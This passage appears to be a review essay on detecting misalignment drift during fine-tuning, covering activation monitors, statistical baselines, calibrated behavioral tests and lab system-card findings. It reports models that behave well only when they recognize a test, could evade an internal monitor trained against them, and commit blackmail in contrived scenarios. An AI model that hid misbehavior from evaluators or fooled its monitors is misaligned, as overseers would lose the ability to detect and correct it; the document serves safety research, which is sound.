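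All five false alarms occurred in runs that later became dangerous. The monitor may have detected trouble early, but small random differences could also explain most of the gaps between alarm and onset, since there were as many late alarms as early ones and the time of onset is uncertain. If all 72 answers are usable, five misaligned ones put a checkpoint over the threshold, and a model with a true misalignment rate of 4% would produce at least that many about one time in six.

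Nghiem and colleagues present the monitor as a low-compute way to decide when to run a full behavioral evaluation. The monitor is trained on the misalignment rate at the same checkpoint, so it learns to recognize misalignment that is already visible in the answers. To test whether it can predict failures, researchers could train the same monitor on the misalignment rate several checkpoints later, or on failures that appear only under different prompts.

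### Where the monitor stops working

The monitor's accuracy also depends on how closely a new run resembles the runs it was trained on. The table shows its accuracy when conditions change, with the alarm threshold still at 6%.

| New condition | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% |
| Phi-4, 14 billion parameters | 0% | 7.4% |
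| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 100% | 0% |
| The same Qwen model, after retraining the monitor on it | 16.4% | 0% |

With full fine-tuning, drift along the main axis reached its full size within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA. The monitor still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its predicted rates were too low. An alarm threshold of 3.5% would have cut the missed share to 8.9%, although the researchers needed the test results to find that threshold.

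The monitor never flagged models that were already misaligned before the new fine-tuning, probably because it measures change and a misaligned model can stay misaligned without changing much. Retraining the monitor on such models didn't solve the problem. It then flagged every checkpoint, safe or not, when the threshold for danger was 5%, 10% or 15%. This matters for developers who fine-tune a downloaded model, because comparing it with the original can't reveal a fault the original already had.

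Long harmless runs also caused false alarms. Over 626 steps of training on Alpaca, the models stayed below the danger threshold but drifted a long way. An alarm based only on distance along the main axis wrongly flagged about 69% of these checkpoints. A version that also accounted for the number of training steps flagged none for three models and 2.8% for the fourth, and it still caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice.

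The monitor also needs examples of dangerous drift to learn from. When Nghiem and colleagues removed all the harmful-advice datasets from its training but kept the other kinds of bad data, it missed 7.6% of the dangerous checkpoints from advice runs. When they also removed the extreme sports data, it missed 68%. That left the Llama monitor with only three dangerous checkpoints to learn from and the Qwen and Gemma monitors with none, so all three missed every dangerous checkpoint. A developer worried about an unknown kind of failure may also have few or no examples to train on.

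### Drift and lost knowledge

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget facts that its new task doesn't test. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 facts it already knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts the original model had known. Accuracy on these other facts rose to 93% as the model learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. The model still answered 99% of the known training questions correctly, so a test on those alone would have missed the loss. Without the unknown facts in training, accuracy on the other known facts stayed at about 96%.

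The same thing happened, to a smaller extent, in ordinary instruction training. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model gave answers that a language model judge preferred 50.5% of the time, up from 38.8%, but its accuracy on known facts ended 2.6 points below its starting point and 7.4 points below the experiment's peak.

To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place is in. Some place names resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, while others were random identifiers. During training, the researchers measured drift on real places as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the original and current activations at layer 14.

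Drift rose to about 5% within the first pass through the data, whether the model was learning random identifiers or realistic names. It stayed there for random identifiers, and the model forgot little, but for realistic names it continued to about 11%, and accuracy on known facts fell by about 10 points. Penalizing changes in the model's output probabilities kept drift near 5% even with realistic names. In the earlier experiment with real facts, the same penalty reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2.

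This study includes a useful comparison with harmless drift, because all the runs drifted equally at first. For the same reason, drift after the first pass couldn't have predicted which model would forget. Drift differed between runs only as the model learned the new facts, which is also when it lost the old ones. The researchers also measured drift on the same held-out facts they used to test for forgetting, so a developer who had those facts could simply have asked the model about them.

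A different measurement, taken before any training, did predict the outcome. The researchers compared the original model's activations for the new names with its activations for real cities. They included two intermediate kinds of names, made by replacing parts of realistic names with random characters.

| Names in the new facts | Similarity to real cities before training | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
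|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two parts replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully realistic | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links each place's activation to a country. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan toward Greece, by an amount proportional to

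k_Bergadena · k_Milan,

where k is the activation that represents each place. The more alike the two activations are, the more one fact interferes with the other. Four conditions are few, and they would fall in the predicted order by chance 1 time in 24. The amount of data also supports the explanation, though. With a million new facts, realistic names caused a loss of 39 points, while random identifiers never caused more than 4. A developer might therefore learn more about the risk of forgetting by comparing the new data with the old model than by waiting for drift to appear.

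### An early forecast for image models

Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, came closer to forecasting failures on different inputs. CLIP matches images to text and can classify many kinds of images without further training. Fine-tuning it for one task usually makes it worse at others. Xia fine-tuned it 48 times on satellite images or pet photos, varying the learning rate, the random seed and whether training used LoRA. After the first of six passes through the data, Xia calculated CKA between the fine-tuned and original models on a few hundred images from the new task. Xia then tested whether this early score predicted how much of its accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of small photos of everyday objects and animals, the model would keep after training.

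The rank correlation between early CKA and retained accuracy was 0.959. Xia then tested the method on 48 more runs, with textures and traffic signs, and found a correlation of 0.938. The drift measurement used only images from the fine-tuning task, while the failures appeared on other images, so a developer could make this forecast without knowing which abilities the model would lose.

Much of the correlation probably comes from the learning rate, which varied by a factor of about 33. A higher rate generally causes both more drift and more forgetting. After one pass on textures and traffic signs, the size of the weight change predicted the outcome as well as CKA did. Forgetting had also started by then, since the results of testing each model on 1,000 labeled CIFAR-100 images already had a correlation of 0.967 with the outcome. Unlike that test, CKA doesn't require those labeled images.

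It is harder to choose between models that do equally well on the new task, and this is when hidden drift matters most. Among the satellite runs within two points of the best validation accuracy, a randomly chosen run would have retained 41.2% of the original CIFAR-100 accuracy on average. The run with the highest CKA retained 50.1%, and the run whose final output vectors had moved least retained 56.9%. Both beat a random choice, but by much less than a correlation of 0.959 suggests.

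Similar drift also had different consequences for different tasks. For each task, Xia selected the fully fine-tuned version with the best validation accuracy. The pet version had drifted further than the traffic-sign version (CKA of 0.68 versus 0.71) but retained more of its CIFAR-100 accuracy (21.8% versus 7.0%). The traffic-sign version trained with LoRA retained 67.2% of its accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 97.6% on photos of food, so an accurate forecast for one set of images may not apply to another.

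### Testing drift on conditional misalignment

Conditionally misaligned language models would provide a stricter test, because they pass the standard questions but fail when a cue appears. Researchers could fine-tune many models with different shares of bad data, keep only those that gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and measure their drift on ordinary prompts. They would then add cues and check whether the models with the most suspicious drift failed most often. For comparison, they would fine-tune other models on good data until they had drifted equally far. OpenAI's mixture experiment did not include cues, and Nghiem and colleagues leave for future work both deliberately hidden backdoors and models that behave differently when they recognize a test.

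Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether internal drift predicts later failures. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to mention whales after a tag, and it showed traces of this behavior on ordinary text. But for the models that Bakman and colleagues trained on harmless advice, drift on a general safety benchmark poorly predicted the questions they failed.

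## How large must a difference be before it means anything?

Every fine-tuning run changes a model's activations, so a difference from the reference model is not a warning sign by itself. A developer first has to find out how much an ordinary run would change the activations. If the difference is the largest of thousands, the developer also has to know how large the largest would be by chance.

### Choosing a baseline

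Repeating a run on the same data with a different random seed shows how much of the drift comes from chance in training. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* did this with Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned on 6,000 medical answers. The share of subtly harmful answers varied from 0% to 100% between models. The paper measured drift along the same seven trait directions as Nghiem and colleagues' monitor. The table gives the drift along five of them, as a percentage of the shift between the model trained on only correct answers and the one trained on only harmful answers.

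| Trait | 25% harmful answers | 50% harmful answers | Difference between two seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54% | 81% | 2% |
| Power-seeking | 20% | 49% | 16% |
| Honesty | 19% | 42% | 12% |
| Corrigibility | 18% | 37% | 21% |
| Confidence | 13% | 35% | 22% |

With 25% harmful answers, only harmlessness moved much further than two runs differing only in random seed might differ, but with 50%, all five measures did. Choosing different test prompts changed the readings by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based only on the choice of prompts would be far too narrow. The estimates of how much seeds matter are also rough, because the study had only three pairs of repeated runs.

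A few control runs can't support a strong conclusion. Even if a suspect run is no different in kind from three control runs, it has a 1 in 4 chance of having drifted furthest. Reducing that chance to 1 in 20 takes 19 control runs, unless the developer assumes a particular distribution for the drift.

A benign run with the same length and settings shows what fine-tuning does regardless of content. Training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading, although its answers became no more self-interested. This shift was about twice as large as the additional shift from harmful content. If both shifts were in the same direction, fine-tuning itself accounted for about two thirds of the harmful model's distance from the original.

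Subtracting a benign run also hides any damage that both runs share. With its step-by-step reasoning switched off, the Qwen model trained on correct advice refused harmful requests 31 percentage points less often than the original. A developer therefore needs both comparisons, one with the benign run to isolate the effect of the data and one with the reference model to see the total change.

Another control keeps the training text but shuffles the labels, so each question is paired with another question's answer. A change that still appears under this control probably reflects the vocabulary or format of the answers, not the task. As a side effect, training on shuffled labels teaches the model to ignore the question.

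Shuffling can also test a monitor. The developer randomly reassigns the labels "safe" and "dangerous" among the training runs, retrains the monitor and checks how well it seems to work. The developer needs to shuffle whole runs, because checkpoints from the same run resemble one another and shuffling them individually would make a lucky result look rarer than it is.

### The largest of two million changes

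In a large dictionary, the latent that changed most will show a large difference even if fine-tuning changed nothing. If each latent's measured difference were just normally distributed noise, about 0.27% of latents would still differ by more than three standard deviations. In a dictionary of 2.1 million latents, the size OpenAI used on GPT-4o, that is about 5,700 latents, and the largest difference would typically be around five standard deviations.

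One remedy is to divide the acceptable chance of a false discovery by the number of latents. To keep the chance of even one false discovery at 5%, the threshold would be about 5.6 standard deviations. But latents are not normally distributed. Most are inactive on most tokens, so a few tokens can produce a large average change. It is safer to compare pairs of control models, record the largest change in any latent for each pair, and flag a latent in the suspect model only if its change exceeds almost all of those maximums.

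Picking the largest change also exaggerates its size. In the disposition study's preliminary run, which covered seven kinds of behavioral tendency, the largest drop was about 18 points, in answers about self-interest. With newly written questions, the drop was 12 points. Picking the largest change among thousands of latents would usually exaggerate more, so a developer should select latents on one set of prompts and measure them on another.

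Held-out prompts do not correct for chance in training, however. If a latent changed by chance during one training run, it will look just as changed on new prompts, and only a second run can show that the change was due to chance. Averaging each latent's change over nine fine-tuned models gave OpenAI's search some protection against this.

Causal tests such as steering need a baseline too, because pushing hard enough in any direction can disrupt a model. Researchers can steer with random latents at the same strength and count only effects larger than the ones those latents produce.

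### When most alarms are false

A monitor with low error rates can still be wrong most of the time when it raises an alarm. Nghiem and colleagues' trait monitor caught 98.2% of dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe ones. If p is the share of checkpoints that are dangerous, the probability that an alarm is right is

0.982p / (0.982p + 0.020(1 − p)).

In the test, 217 of 468 checkpoints were dangerous, so p was 46% and an alarm was correct about 98% of the time. Most developers would expect a much lower share. Suppose it is 1%. Out of 10,000 checkpoints, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor catches 98 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 198. Only 98 of its 296 alarms, or about 33%, are correct.

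The monitor would still save work. The developer would run a full evaluation on 296 checkpoints instead of 10,000, and only about 1 in 5,400 of the checkpoints it skipped would be dangerous. But the 33% chance that an alarm is right is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 0.4% to 4.4%. An alarm would be right 71% of the time at the lowest rate in that interval and 18% of the time at the highest.

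It is also unclear how often the monitor would flag a run that stays safe throughout. It raised no alarms in the 12 such runs in the main test, but with so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence.

A second test can help if its errors are independent of the first one's. If 1% of checkpoints are dangerous, a checkpoint flagged by two independent tests with these error rates would be dangerous 96% of the time. Another probe of the same activations would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so a test of behavior is a better choice.

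### A behavioral test that states its precision

Behavioral tests are also noisy, and the disposition study is mainly an attempt to measure that noise. It tested whether models decline resources they don't need, accept being stopped or modified, and refuse harmful requests. The first two topics had 30 questions each, in six wordings. Each model answered everything twice, and another language model classified the answers as aligned or not.

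The two sets of answers show how much a score varies when nothing has changed. On self-interest, their scores typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and only 2% to 16% from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than finding a better classifier.

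The study defines the smallest detectable drift as the change the test would detect 80% of the time. This equals 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 for significance at the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% detection rate. On self-interest, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for Qwen with reasoning on, and 6.5 to 11 points for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama 3.1 8B. Halving this threshold takes four times as many questions.

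Small differences in rare behavior take far more data to detect. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers from each model, and repeated answers to the same question are not independent. Small differences on the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment therefore warrant caution, however many answers researchers sample.

In this study, reasoning hid the effect of the harmful training. The table shows the change in Qwen's share of aligned answers about self-interest, relative to the model trained on correct advice, alongside the internal reading for power-seeking.

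| Harmful answers in training | Change with reasoning on | Change with reasoning off | Internal reading, share of full shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 100% |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers would have passed a standard evaluation with reasoning on, although its activations had shifted most of the way toward those of the fully harmful model. The change mattered with reasoning off, and operators sometimes turn reasoning off to save time and money. In a separate experiment on the same model, just 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the effect, reducing the drop from 21 points to 5.

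This is a clear case of internal drift behind apparently intact behavior, but it doesn't show that internal measurements were necessary. The study took those measurements with reasoning off, and the model's answers in that setting also revealed the problem. The results with reasoning on come from several server setups, whose scores for the same unmodified model varied by up to 3 points. That variation is as large as the smallest detectable drift, so a small change could have gone unnoticed even with reasoning on.

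The two approaches have different requirements and weaknesses.

| | Internal measurements | Calibrated behavioral test |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Activations or weights of both models | Permission to question both models |
| Preparation | Trait directions, a dictionary or labeled training runs, depending on the method | Questions on each tendency and a checked classifier |
| Controls | Benign run, repeated seeds | Benign run, repeated seeds, repeated answers |
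| Main weakness | Can flag harmless changes | Misses tendencies, settings and cues that the questions leave out |

A model can also defeat a behavioral method by behaving well only when it recognizes a test. Two language models gave the study's questions an average rating of 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. The questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but another model might still hide its drift deliberately. Internal methods have a similar problem. A model trained against an internal monitor may stop triggering it while keeping the behavior the monitor was meant to detect.

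Some of these checks are now available in SafeTune, a software library that Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. SafeTune measures the average drop in a model's refusal rate across seven benchmarks, and it can also locate refusal directions and safety circuits. Its repair methods are weight patches, retraining with a safety constraint, unlearning and steering. A weight patch takes seconds but requires reference models, while retraining takes hours and requires the fine-tuning data.

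SafeTune's main score measures only behavior. It is also an average, so it can hide a problem on one benchmark, where a 35-point drop lowers the score by only 5 points. Seth and colleagues warn against treating a higher average as proof of safety, and they report wrongful refusals of harmless requests separately.

### What laboratories report

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the commercial model's pre-release testing, describes a search for changed latents. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot from post-training, the stage after pretraining, and checked that it fit other snapshots about as well. They then compared an early snapshot with the final model on eight sets of prompts.

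Latents for fake or fictional content were among the ten that increased most on several misalignment tests, which suggested that the model had become more sensitive to artificial scenarios. Few latents changed on the control text, which came from pretraining data, while many changed on ordinary chat questions but mostly represented chat formatting. The top ten for the misalignment tests also included latents for code syntax and word fragments, so ranking in the top ten was weak evidence by itself.

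To test causation, the researchers steered the model away from 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. They used 100 scenarios that tempted the model to misbehave, which it never did without steering. With some of the directions suppressed, it misbehaved in up to 8% or 9% of the scenarios. Suppressing ten random latents at the same strength as the chosen ones caused no misbehavior, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation.

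The 8–9% figure is the largest of 14 results, and the researchers had tuned the steering strength to get clear effects, so it probably overstates the typical effect. In a second set of scenarios, suppression produced one or a few misaligned actions in 50 trials, and in a third it produced none. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behavior depended partly on recognizing tests, though even with suppression the model misbehaved no more than the earlier Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic recommended more realistic tests and routine internal audits before release, but no changes to the model.

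Google DeepMind uses the term "post-training diffing" for a method that compares training data instead of activations. Its paper *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) applies the method to supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers. The researchers fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied which model had written the answers. The model trained on Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers committed blackmail in a contrived test and often doubted that the year was 2026. Neither problem persisted when the researchers used the original Olmo answers.

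They then swapped the answers to selected prompts and compared the results with those of random swaps. Swapping the answers to 734 prompts that involved dates was enough to add or remove the doubts about the year, and swapping 540 that involved role-play was enough to add or remove blackmail. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect, so filtering out examples of an unwanted behavior may not prevent it. The link between blackmail and role-play is less specific than it seems, because almost every group of prompts they tried affected blackmail, including one with only 89.

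Google DeepMind's companion post, *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, attributes most of Gemini's safety-related properties to pretraining and supervised fine-tuning rather than later stages such as reinforcement learning. The team did not expect this result and plans to use it in future safety work.

Anthropic also monitored activations at large scale during reinforcement learning, according to its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026). *Section 4b*, a page from an unofficial summary of the card, reports that the monitoring used latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking. Another page, *White-Box Interpretability*, notes that a latent's effects can change during post-training. If so, a rise in the same latent may mean different things early and late in training.

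Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behavior had been modest, so the company decided to keep watching the trend.

Evidence from behavior has had clearer consequences. An assessment during Claude 4's training exposed problems, including blackmail in fictional scenarios, that convinced Anthropic to improve its safety training. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of incidents involving models' behavior in cybersecurity evaluations.
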